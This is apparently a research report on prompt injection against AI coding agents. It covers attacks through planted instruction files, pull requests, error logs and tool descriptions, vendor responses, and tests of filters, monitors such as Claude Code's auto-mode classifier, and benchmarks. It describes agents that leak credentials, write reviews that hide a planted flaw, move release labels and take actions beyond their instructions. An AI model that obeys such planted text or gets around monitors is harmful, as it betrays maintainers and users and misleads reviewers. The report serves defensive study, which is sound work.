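The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs for each model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. The search doesn't show how many of these files let strangers start the agent.

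The researchers used two attacks to compare text and file. One made the agent post a secret credential in its review, and the other made it overlook a flaw. In the second attack, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens unsafely, and the planted file contained a claim that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude then wrote that the module handled them appropriately, although it flagged the flaw when the file was absent.

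| Models | Worked as text | Worked as a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Neither attack | Both attacks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Overlooked flaw only | Both attacks |
| GPT-4o-mini | Both attacks | Both attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Neither attack | Neither attack |

The file succeeded where the text failed in 10 of 14 comparisons, and both succeeded in the other four. This count excludes Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both files. Including them makes the result 10 of 18.

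Each model followed a given instruction in either all five runs or none, but five runs are too few to establish a precise rate. The researchers calculated that a model that never complied in five runs could still have a true rate as high as 43.4%, and one that always complied could have a rate as low as 56.6%. Since these ranges don't overlap, the difference between text and file is probably real. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 might still follow such a file in a substantial minority of attempts.

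Differences in wording could explain part of the gap. The text version of the second attack posed as an audit notice, while the file version set out a rule about the scope of the review. To check this, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack for each position. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 file versions worked and all 20 text versions failed, so the exact wording seems to matter little for that model.

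The software around the model is a better explanation. Claude's prompt in Anthropic's workflow includes the instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, so a model that obeys a planted file is following its prompt. Nothing marks the planted file as a stranger's work. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't help, because the attacker's instruction is now in CLAUDE.md.

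The researchers repeated the two Claude attacks on the code hosts GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they had written themselves. Attacks through the instruction file worked in all five runs on both hosts. Attacks through the description always failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole the credential in all five runs and hid the flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description as much authority as the instruction file, but they didn't check.

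Newer models may be more resistant, but the pattern isn't consistent. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed both files. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, and all three companies have since released newer models.

### A workflow that trusted an error log

*GitInject* also describes a workflow that treated an error log as a source of instructions. When a test failed, the workflow sent the log to Claude with a prompt to fix the failure and carry out any deployment steps mentioned in the log. The researchers added a test whose error message contained such a step. In all five runs, Claude moved the project's release label to an unreviewed version of the code, which anyone downloading that release would then have received.

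The attack worked only from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it as an outside contributor, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks before it runs. Only people who already had permission to add code to the repository could therefore use the attack. A small change to the starting condition might have let anyone use it.

### What the countermeasures cost

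The researchers tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five review tasks without attacks to see how much each defence interfered with legitimate work.

| Defence | Attacks stopped (of 9) | Honest tasks lost (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't save the GitHub credential in the project folder | 3 | 0 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 | 1 |
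| Delete Markdown files before the review | 6 | 1 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 0 | 1 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 9 | 1 |
| Credential setting, command limits and file deletion together | 7 | 1 |
| The same three plus trusted authors only | 9 | 2 |

The credential setting is the easiest to recommend because it takes a one-line change and had no downside in the tests. GitHub's checkout step normally stores an access token in the project folder, where the agent can read it, and the change prevents this. The change doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key that Google's agent uses to reach its model.

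Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside the trusted list. This doesn't make the agent harder to fool, and a hostile instruction file that a maintainer has already merged would still work. Outside contributors also get no automated review, which defeats the purpose for a project that wants help with strangers' code.

The hidden flaw was the hardest attack to stop. It succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention the flaw, which requires no commands, so restricting commands doesn't prevent it. Removing the agent's power to merge doesn't help much either, because the misleading review still reaches the maintainer.

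Deleting Markdown files prevents the file version of this attack but not the text version. It also keeps the agent from reviewing documentation, and it may miss other files that carry instructions. Gemini CLI, for example, loads custom commands from files in another format, though the researchers didn't test those. Vendors add such formats with new releases, so a project's list of files to delete can quickly go out of date. A workflow could instead take all its agent settings from the project's main branch, which outsiders can't change. This would keep the owner's guidance and ignore an outsider's version until someone accepts it.

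With the first three defences combined, two attacks remained. One was the text version of the hidden flaw. The other was a pull request padded to GitHub's size limit, which did no harm beyond costing the project up to $1.11 in model charges.

### How vendors replied

Vendors' replies to security reports show which channels they think they should protect. The table covers attacks from earlier sections.

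| Reported problem | Vendor's reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Filenames in Copilot Chat | Microsoft: intended design | None planned |
| Filenames in Windsurf | Windsurf: some protections already exist | None when Tenable published |
| Long names in Windows login events | Microsoft: below the threshold for immediate servicing | None reported |
| Fake error reports in Sentry | Sentry: "technically not defensible" | Filter for one test string |
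| Titles read by Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic: critical | One command blocked |
| Comments read by Gemini CLI Action | Google: confirmed | Warnings added to the system prompt |
| Hidden comments read by GitHub's Copilot agent | GitHub: known architectural limitation | None reported |
| Planted logs missed by Google's Model Armor filter | Google: outside its reward programme | None reported |

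Microsoft's reply on filenames relies on Workspace Trust, a Visual Studio Code feature that asks users whether they trust the people who wrote the files in a folder. According to Tenable, Microsoft decided in October 2025 that the behaviour fitted this feature's design. Windsurf shows users the same question, and Tenable reports that the company saw it as a partial protection. Windsurf treated the report as a bug, queued it in August 2025 and was still considering a solution in September.

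LevelBlue asked whether Microsoft had overlooked the excess length of the username and domain fields. Microsoft's reply was about Windows, not an AI product, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat the same text in one of its own AI assistants.

SecurityWeek reported the replies about agents on GitHub, and its account of the fixes relies on Guan, the researcher who found the flaws. Anthropic rated the problem critical but paid only a $100 bounty. It blocked the command that lists running processes but left the agent with other tools that a security review doesn't need. Guan thinks a reworded attack would still work, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

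Google gave Shah the bluntest reply, excluding bypasses of its safety filters "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah also reported failures in Microsoft's filter, but his paper records no reply.

Most of these replies became public through the people who reported the flaws. Many of those people work for security companies, and Shah works for a cloud competitor of Google. Sentry's position is especially uncertain because the accounts of it trace back to Tenet. Infosecurity Magazine says Tenet also reported its later attacks to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June 2026, but gives no response from any of them.

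### Six vendors and one flaw

GhostApproval offers a fairer comparison because six vendors received a report of the same flaw. The security company Wiz found that a project could disguise a link to a sensitive file as an ordinary settings file. In several products, the user approved an edit to what looked like the settings file, but the agent changed the sensitive file.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists fixes from Amazon, Google and Cursor. Amazon rated the flaw high severity, and Cursor rated it critical. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report and then stopped responding, although Wiz lists their fixes as in progress. Anthropic replied that the problem was "outside our threat model". It argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*).

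Anthropic later told Wiz, in an update reproduced by ThreatCluster, that the refusal was an automatic reply from the system that sorts incoming reports. It added that Claude Code had introduced a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz's table lists the later version 2.1.42, so the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that Claude Code now warns users before it writes to sensitive files.

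The automatic reply is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's considered policy. The fixes from the other three companies are more informative, because they show that those vendors accepted responsibility for what an approval dialog displays, even in a folder the user had trusted.

### Is trusting the folder enough?

The vendors reasonably argue that once a user trusts a hostile project's folder, blocking its filenames would remove only one of many dangers. Some project files can run code as soon as the user accepts the folder, so an attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. A vendor also can't tell which strangers a user has good reason to trust.

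However, the question gives users little real choice. Tenable points out that a Windsurf user who answers "no" loses the AI chat features, which are the reason many people use the product. She can't ask the assistant whether a downloaded project looks safe without first declaring that she trusts its authors. A limited mode that let the assistant read the files but not run commands or open web pages would suit her better.

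The answer can also become outdated. A user who trusts a project's maintainers may answer before a stranger has contributed anything, then later open that stranger's proposed change in the same folder.

In an automated workflow, no user is present to be asked whether they trust the folder. The maintainer who installed the workflow chose to let an agent review outside code, not to let it follow instructions in that code. The argument about trusted folders therefore does not support loading instruction files from unmerged changes in these workflows.

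### Can a logging service judge its customers' text?

Sentry also has a good reason not to filter reports by their content. Real error messages often contain commands and suggested repairs, and Sentry can't know which of them suit a customer's software. A filter loose enough to keep the useful reports would miss attacks with new wording. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet itself thinks a broad fix by the platform would be difficult, because the underlying problem is that agents treat tool output as instructions.

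Microsoft could make a similar argument for Windows. Enforcing the documented username limit would have left little room for LevelBlue's planted text, but would also have discarded part of the evidence.

This defence is much weaker for products that the same companies build for agents. Sentry has to accept strangers' reports, but it also connects agents to them through its MCP server. The server could return strangers' text in a separate field marked as coming from outside, so that a forged heading wouldn't look like one of Sentry's own. Labels wouldn't stop every attack, but Sentry could add them without judging whether a report is honest, because it already knows where each field came from.

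Sentry has even less excuse for Seer, its AI agent, which repeated a planted fix as its own finding. Sentry was then giving advice, not just storing text for a customer. A developer could reasonably expect the company to vouch for that advice, or at least to show which parts came from an unverified report.

Google's reward programme excludes filter failures, though the company may still fix problems it doesn't pay for. Filters will always miss some attacks, so paying for each one could become expensive. Still, the exclusion removes an incentive for outside researchers to look for failures, and customers who rely on the filter would benefit from hearing about them.

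### Who is left responsible?

The replies leave much of the defence to the person or company that runs the agent. *Agentjacking*, The Next Web's account, summarises the result as "Nobody wants to own the fix". For filenames, Microsoft relies on the user's decision to trust the folder. Sentry leaves planted text for whoever builds or connects the agent to handle.

The company that runs the agent controls which credentials the agent can reach and whether one agent may both read outside text and change production systems. Tenet, quoted in SecurityWeek, thinks the danger arises wherever one agent has both abilities. The company can usually separate them without the vendor's help, and it can also add *GitInject*'s credential setting by itself for further protection.

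A customer has little control over how the agent's software builds the prompt. It generally can't move commit messages out of Claude Code's system prompt, and couldn't make an approval dialog show a file's true location. Only the agent's developer can reliably fix those problems. The developer also knows, or can find out, which channels its software loads automatically.

The case for vendor responsibility is therefore strongest on where vendors place text and how much authority they give it. Vendors cannot guarantee that a filename or log entry is trustworthy, but they can keep it out of their own instructions and require approval before the agent acts on it.

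Whether a vendor counts something as a vulnerability also affects what customers learn. Amazon's and Cursor's versions of GhostApproval have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which companies use to check whether they run an affected version. Tenable obtained an entry for the Windsurf filename attack too, although Windsurf had not released a fix. SecurityWeek reports Tenet's claim that Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Desktop without creating an entry. A company that relies on the catalogue could miss that leak, and would be even less likely to hear about behaviour that a vendor describes as intended.

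### Channels, authors and trust

The table shows who can write to each channel and how the tested products treated its text. Many of these tests used versions that vendors have since updated.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Trust in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Maintainers, and anyone who opens a pull request if the workflow loads the proposed version | Treated as the owner's guidance; seven of nine models in *GitInject* followed planted files |
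| Commit subjects and branch names | Contributors whose work the user merges or opens | Part of the system prompt in Claude Code |
| Filenames | Anyone who contributed to the project | Added to the user's message in Copilot Chat and Windsurf; Codex sees them only when it lists files |
| Issue and pull request titles | Usually anyone with an account on the code host | Copied into the agent's task in Cline's workflow and Claude Code Security Review |
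| Pull request and issue descriptions | Usually anyone with an account on the code host | Often in the task prompt, but six of nine models in *GitInject* resisted every attempt to steal data or sway a review |
| Tool descriptions | The server's publisher, or someone who takes over the server | Loaded as tool definitions; five of seven products tested didn't check them |
| Tool error messages | The tool's maker, and anyone whose input the message repeats | Tool output, but some models follow the advice as a repair step |
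| Error reports and application logs | Anyone with a public key, or whose input causes an error | Tool output from an approved service; some agents ran planted commands despite warnings |
| Security logs | Anyone who sends a request or attempts a login | Treated as evidence; some models accept a false explanation in them |
| Image descriptions and hidden page text | The page's author, and sometimes people who upload content | Page content, often with no sign that people can't see it |

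## Do filters, monitors and benchmarks cover these channels?

Filters, monitors and benchmarks cover these channels only partly. In the LogJack study, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted logs and Google's caught none. In their developer's tests, monitors that compare an agent's actions with the user's request block most dangerous commands, but they can't catch an attack that only changes what the agent reports. The best-known benchmarks plant text mainly in emails, documents and web pages. Simulated benchmarks can also miss attacks that work on real systems.

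### Filters that read the input

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads text before the agent does and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. In April 2026, Shah tested several filters on LogJack's 32 planted logs. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught only one, which contained an explicit claim to override the agent's instructions. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI also caught one, and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results, so it could not catch any.

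The filters did catch the same planted text when Shah removed the surrounding log format, though he gives no figures. He thinks timestamps, service names and error traces make an instruction look like ordinary operational text.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, offers the broader explanation that filters work on text laid out like their training examples. Liu tested 15 openly available filters on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and coding answers, and on tool results from two simulated agent benchmarks. These were AgentDojo, in which assistants handle email, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In τ-bench, Liu planted the attack text in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

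The table shows six of the filters. The first column of figures gives false alarms at each filter's normal setting. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted each filter to flag only 1% of harmless text.

| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, product names | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
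| Prompt Guard 2 86M (Meta) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best filter on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA examples and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in product names, though the 53 appear as short prompts instead of tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the product names containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other instructions, so training on these instructions didn't help once they appeared in a new format. The same thing may have happened in LogJack.

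An agent that loses a harmless tool result to a false alarm may not be able to finish its task. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. At normal settings, false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard and 69.1% with ProtectAI v2.

The newest filters are clearly better on tool results, and Horizon-Labs had a high detection rate and almost no false alarms. But Liu used fixed, published attacks and regards the detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker could adapt to a particular filter. The tests also included no logs or error messages. Liu didn't test the cloud providers' filters, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Shah's test, so it's unclear whether those filters have improved since April.

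*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested two general safety filters, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on agents that read planted filenames, files and terminal output. It chose tasks on which attacks often worked. The average attack success rate was 58.2% with no defence and about 44% with either filter. Reminding the agent after every tool result to follow only the user's original request reduced the rate to 14.3%. The comparison is approximate because *INFUSE* ran some defences on fewer tasks than others. The reminder might not have helped in Tenet's tests, where planted code posed as the fix the user had requested and agents ran it despite warnings.

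Another kind of filter, called a probe, reads the agent's internal activity while the agent processes a text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that the usual test of probes is too easy. A classifier given only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation scored 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard probes also raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of conversations with no injection.

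Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut these false alarms to between 4% and 27% across six open models. The improved probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications it hadn't seen in training, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the alarm threshold.

### Why ordinary security tools see nothing unusual

Many companies monitor their developers' computers with endpoint security software, which checks running programs, and firewalls, which check network connections. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's warning that both may struggle to detect its attack. In Tenet's words, "Every action in the chain is authorized". The developer has approved the agent, the agent runs under the developer's account, and installing a package is a normal part of the job.

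This is a vendor's argument about how the tools work, not a measurement, but it is plausible. GitHub's firewall, for instance, didn't stop Guan's attack on the Copilot agent. A monitor needs access to the user's request to recognise such an attack.

### Monitors that compare actions with the request

The best-documented monitor of this kind is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

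1. The agent proposes an action. Claude Code allows it immediately if it only reads or searches, or if it edits a file inside the project.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations.
3. The classifier makes a quick decision. If it flags the action, it reasons at greater length before deciding whether to block it.
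4. After an allowed action runs, a probe checks the result for signs of injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the result.

If the classifier doesn't see tool results, text planted in them can't influence it directly. It can still flag a dangerous action by the agent, such as sending passwords to a stranger, without seeing the file that prompted it.

In Anthropic's tests, the complete classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases (about nine) in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. When it used the quick decision alone, the classifier missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

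None of these tests directly measures resistance to injection. The 52 cases were overeager attempts to help, and Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch such attempts and honest mistakes. The result may still carry over to many injections, because the classifier evaluates the action regardless of its cause. It is less likely to carry over to attacks such as Tenet's, in which the planted command looks like part of what the user requested.

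The design also leaves some attacks from earlier sections out of the classifier's view:

- The agent's final answer isn't a tool call. A security summary that names the wrong computer, or a code review that omits a flaw, would never reach the classifier.
- Edits inside the project go ahead automatically. In Li and colleagues' attack through a commit message, Claude Code's only harmful step was to add a line to a project file.
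- The classifier can't check a value against the tool result it came from. If a poisoned tool description changes the recipient of an email, the classifier may have no way to know the correct address.

Human approval, which both Tenet and Shah recommend, may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. In a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its feature beats manual approval.

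Tests of Claude Code's auto mode against injections have produced very different results. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injections against Claude Opus 5 in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. In August 2026, Rehberger published an attack outside that set that worked in three of five runs, and variants that worked in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but these successes show that the zero result applies only to the attacks tested.

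Other monitors have similar weaknesses. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent proposes the same action anyway, planted text probably prompted it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested MELON on 40 attacks that applied only under a stated condition and tried to change the content of the user's own task. The attacks succeeded seven times with no defence and eight times with MELON. An attack that depends on the user's request may stay inactive when MELON hides that request, in which case the second run doesn't detect it.

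CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before reading untrusted data, let only one of the 40 attacks through, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simplified version of CaMeL and an adapted version of Progent, which permits only the commands a task should need. Neither measurably reduced attacks on any of five models, and attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more frequent with Progent. Those agents did everything through a single shell tool, which is hard to restrict by task, so the original systems may do better with more specific tools.

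### Which channels the benchmarks include

Developers often judge a defence by its benchmark score, so a channel missing from the benchmark can go unprotected without anyone noticing. Three suites from 2026 test a wider range of channels than older suites. *LivePI* (2026) has 169 cases, the suite in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) has 1,120 cases across 16 channels, and INFUSE combines 56 attacks with 40 tasks.

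| Benchmark | Where it plants text |
|---|---|
| BIPIA | Emails, tables and coding answers |
| InjecAgent | Results of single, simulated tool calls |
| AgentDojo | Emails, calendar entries, reviews and similar records |
| WASP | Web pages, including parts that people don't see |
| *LivePI* | Chat, email, documents and public code repositories |
| *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* | Examples include email headers, code comments, PDF metadata and hidden characters |
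| Nguyen and colleagues (INFUSE) | Filenames, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives |

More specialised suites cover other channels. LogJack tests attacks through logs, MCPTox tests attacks through tool descriptions, and MCP Security Bench includes false error messages. *NetInjectBench* (2026) is for agents that manage computer networks. Each suite uses its own models, attacks and definition of success, so their results can't show which channel is most dangerous.

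INFUSE comes closest to covering the overlooked channels in one test, and it records when an agent reads a log, an error message or repository metadata. In 26,220 trials without a defence, attacks on 19 models succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. However, INFUSE groups its headline results by model, task and type of harm, not by channel. Its agents have only the shell tool, so it can't test how one tool's description affects another. It also puts the planted text at the end of the file or message in 50 of its 56 attacks, whereas the middle worked best in Patel and Pai's tests of error messages.

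INFUSE also shows how much an attack's success depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex with the same models, only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because attacks chosen for having worked once tend to succeed less often when repeated.

A large number of test cases doesn't guarantee variety. Chang and colleagues reviewed nine benchmarks, including one with 208,095 attack texts that cover just four scenarios. They classified attacks by nine properties, such as whether people can see the planted text and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Of the 144 possible pairings of categories from different properties, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks. AgentDojo and the benchmark based on the Gray Swan competition don't state whether the agent should trust the source of each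 planted text.

Their 40 new attacks show why such gaps matter. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 of the AgentDojo attacks they were based on, but seven of the new versions succeeded. Even this classification has no category for the input channel, so a benchmark could include every pairing without ever testing text planted in a filename.

### Attacks that simulated benchmarks miss

A simulated benchmark can include the right channel and still wrongly predict whether an attack will work. *GitInject* compared live attacks on GitHub workflows with the predictions of three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools. It adapted ten attack tasks to all three and compared 69 combinations of attack, model and user request, 14 of which worked in live runs.

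| Simulator | Working attacks it missed (of 14) | Failed attacks it predicted would work (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 |

The simulators missed attacks because they leave out things found on a real GitHub machine. In one attack, the agent ran a command that reads a saved credential. The command returned the credential on GitHub but nothing in the simulation, so the simulation recorded a failure even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo didn't reproduce protections that block some attacks on the real machine, so it wrongly predicted that those attacks would succeed.

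InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results in 79.7% of cases, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, but they detected none of the working attacks. Most attacks failed in live runs, so a simulator that always predicts failure would have a high agreement rate.

The researchers caution that none of the three was designed for this setting and that the gap doesn't reveal a flaw in the benchmarks. Their choice of tasks also probably made the share of attacks missed higher than it would be in a more typical sample, because six of the ten attacks relied on files, credentials or settings that exist only on a real machine. The comparison is still good evidence that a clean result in a simulator can't establish that a GitHub workflow is safe.

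Live tests can also rule out attacks that would succeed in a simulator. In one case, a planted error log led an agent to move a project's release label. An AgentDojo-style test would have reported this as a serious outside threat, although outsiders couldn't start that workflow.

### Noticing an injection and resisting it

Benchmarks and monitoring teams sometimes count how often an agent reports an injection, but this is a poor measure of safety because an agent can notice planted text and follow it anyway, or ignore it without comment. In LogJack, Qwen3 Coder Next flagged an injection in only 14 of 160 trials but issued no dangerous command in 94, so in at least 80 trials it avoided dangerous commands without flagging anything.

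Claude Opus 4.6 flagged an injection in 128 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 25. Shah treats this, and similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as evidence that detection doesn't prevent dangerous actions. The totals can't establish that, because the 25 trials might all be among the 32 that Opus didn't flag. Individual trials are better evidence. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious address from a planted command and ran the rest. Detection may still help some models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to act on the planted errors in VATS whenever its reasoning identified the risk.

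INFUSE counts an agent that quotes or discusses the planted text as hijacked only if the text affects its actions or decisions. The automated judge recorded outright refusals in at most 1.0% of any model's trials. When people read a sample of 211 trials, they found 60 in which the agent complied, 34 in which it recognised the attack and declined, and 117 in which it did neither. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included many disputed trials, so these aren't typical rates. But they show that an agent's failure to report an attack is weak evidence of whether it was hijacked. A team that relies on an agent's own alerts would have no record of most attacks the agent ignored, and might also miss the ones it obeyed.

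## What would a complete account of an agent's inputs require?

A complete account would link every piece of text in an agent's context to everyone who could have written it. A team can produce one for a simple agent, but an agent that runs shell commands or reads other models' summaries soon receives text that nobody can trace. It is more practical to list the few sources that deserve trust, treat everything else as untrusted, and limit what the agent can do after reading it. However, the agent may then complete fewer tasks. FIDES, a 2025 system that restricts actions according to where text came from, stopped every attack its developers counted in a benchmark but completed only about half of the users' tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

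### What each entry records

An agent rarely knows who actually wrote a text, so the account has to name everyone who had the chance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for text that combines several sources. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, and *W* is the set of possible writers, then

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

If Ann and Bob could write one file, and Bob and Carol could write another, any of the three may have contributed to a text made from both. So when an error report quotes a visitor's input, its possible writers include every visitor and the company that runs the error tracker. Likewise, the possible writers of a model's output, such as a summary of a conversation, include everyone who could have written anything in the model's context.

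The names alone don't tell a defender how dangerous a text is. Each entry in the account needs six items:

- the source, down to the individual field or file
- the possible writers
- when the text loads, such as at the start of a session or after a particular tool call
- its trust level, including which part of the prompt it enters
- whether a person sees it before the agent acts on it
- which actions the agent can take after reading it

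### An example for one coding agent

Suppose a small company uses a coding agent on its public repository. The agent can edit files, run shell commands, open web pages and fetch reports from the company's error tracker. It also uses one MCP server, run by an outside supplier, to search software documentation. The table shows what the company's account of the agent's inputs might look like.

| Text | Possible writers | When it loads | Trust level | Does a person see it first? |
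|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user, and the author of anything she pastes | Start of each turn | User | Yes |
| Instruction file | Anyone whose change the company merged, or whose branch the user opens | Session start | Owner's guidance | Only if she opens it |
| Commit subjects | Contributors | Session start | System prompt | Partly, because code hosts shorten long ones |
| Filenames and source code | Contributors, and authors of copied code | When the agent lists or opens files | Tool output | Sometimes |
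| Error report: message | Anyone with the tracker's public key | When the agent fetches the report | Tool output | Seldom |
| Error report: number and time received | The tracker's operator | When the agent fetches the report | Tool output | Seldom |
| MCP tool description | The supplier, or anyone who takes over its server | When the software fetches the definition | Tool definition | Perhaps once, at approval |
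| MCP search results | The supplier, and the documents' authors | After a search | Tool output | No |
| Web page | The site's owner, advertisers and commenters | When the agent opens the page | Tool output | Visible parts, if she looks |
| Shell output | The program's authors, and the authors of any text it prints | After a command | Tool output | In passing |
| Stored memory | The agent, and everyone whose text it had read | Session start | Often guidance | Seldom |
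| Another agent's report | That agent, and everyone whose text it had read | When that agent finishes | Tool output or a message | Seldom |
| Summary of a long session | The model, and everyone whose text was in the session | When the context fills up | Conversation history | Seldom |

The table leaves out the sixth item because it would be the same in every row. This agent has one set of permissions, so it can run a command or open a web page after reading any of these texts. A stranger with the tracker's public key can therefore send text to an agent that can run shell commands. The company could learn this from the account without testing any attacks.

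The error report has two rows because a stranger writes its message and the tracker assigns its number. A single row for "error tracker" would have to mark both as trusted or both as untrusted.

Teams easily overlook memory, the notes some agents save for later sessions, because the agent itself appears to be the author. If an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves a note based on it, the note may load on Tuesday as guidance, with no sign that a stranger influenced it. Reports from other agents raise the same problem. The US National Security Agency's security guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, planted text can spread through the whole chain.

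### How to check the list

A team can check its list by recording what the model actually receives:

1. Save the complete text of each request that the agent's software sends to the model, over a range of ordinary tasks.
2. Use software to match each span with a known source, such as a file in the repository or a stored tool result.
3. Look at whatever is left. It came either from a channel missing from the list or from a program that changed the text on the way.

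Asking the agent to write out its own context is easier, and Trail of Bits learned the format of Copilot's prompt this way. But a model can omit or invent text, so a saved request is better evidence.

The team can use markers to find out which outsiders can get text into the agent's context. It puts a different random string, containing no instruction, in every field an outsider could write to, such as a filename, a commit subject, an error message, the description of an image on a test page, or a tool description on a test server. It then runs ordinary tasks and searches the saved requests for the strings. A marker in the system prompt or a tool definition is the most urgent finding, because it shows that an outsider can put text where models learn to obey it.

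Failing to find a marker is weaker evidence than finding one, because the agent may read that field during some other task, or the software may have shortened or encoded the string. A summary can also drop a random string but keep the meaning of the text around it. To test summaries, the team could plant a harmless invented fact, such as a false codename for the project, and check whether the summary restates it. These tests don't measure whether the model would obey an instruction in the same field.

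The team should run the test on the real system, because *GitInject* found that a simulation can leave out details that determine whether an attack works.

The closest published example is probably Li and colleagues' study of 12 agents, which used random strings in a similar way. Its results describe the products but not the error tracker or MCP servers that a particular company connects to them. Seymour's test of log fields covers another part of the problem. A company would still have to combine both kinds of test and work out for itself who could write to each input.

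### Why the list is never finished

Shell output is the hardest entry to complete. A command can print a file, a web server's reply or the messages of any program on the machine. Installing one package may print text from dozens of others. The accurate entry for possible writers is often "anyone", unless the company lets the agent run only a few commands and understands their output.

For summaries, the union rule still gives the right set of possible writers, but the set soon becomes too large to be useful. Once the agent has read one web page, the page's author is a possible writer of everything the model produces for the rest of the session. If the software doesn't carry the set forward, the summary looks like the model's own work, as the planted advice did when Sentry's AI repeated it.

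Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that tries to narrow the set of possible writers behind a model's reply. It estimates which earlier messages influenced the reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply can't contain anything from the messages left out, so it has fewer possible writers. The method requires extra work for each reply, and Costa and colleagues left it out of their own system for simplicity.

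The list also goes out of date. A new version of a product may load files that the old one ignored, and a connected service may change without the user updating anything. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server replaced its harmless tool description after the second use. The new description led the agent to leak WhatsApp messages it could read through a separate, trusted server. An audit on the day of installation would have recorded only the harmless description.

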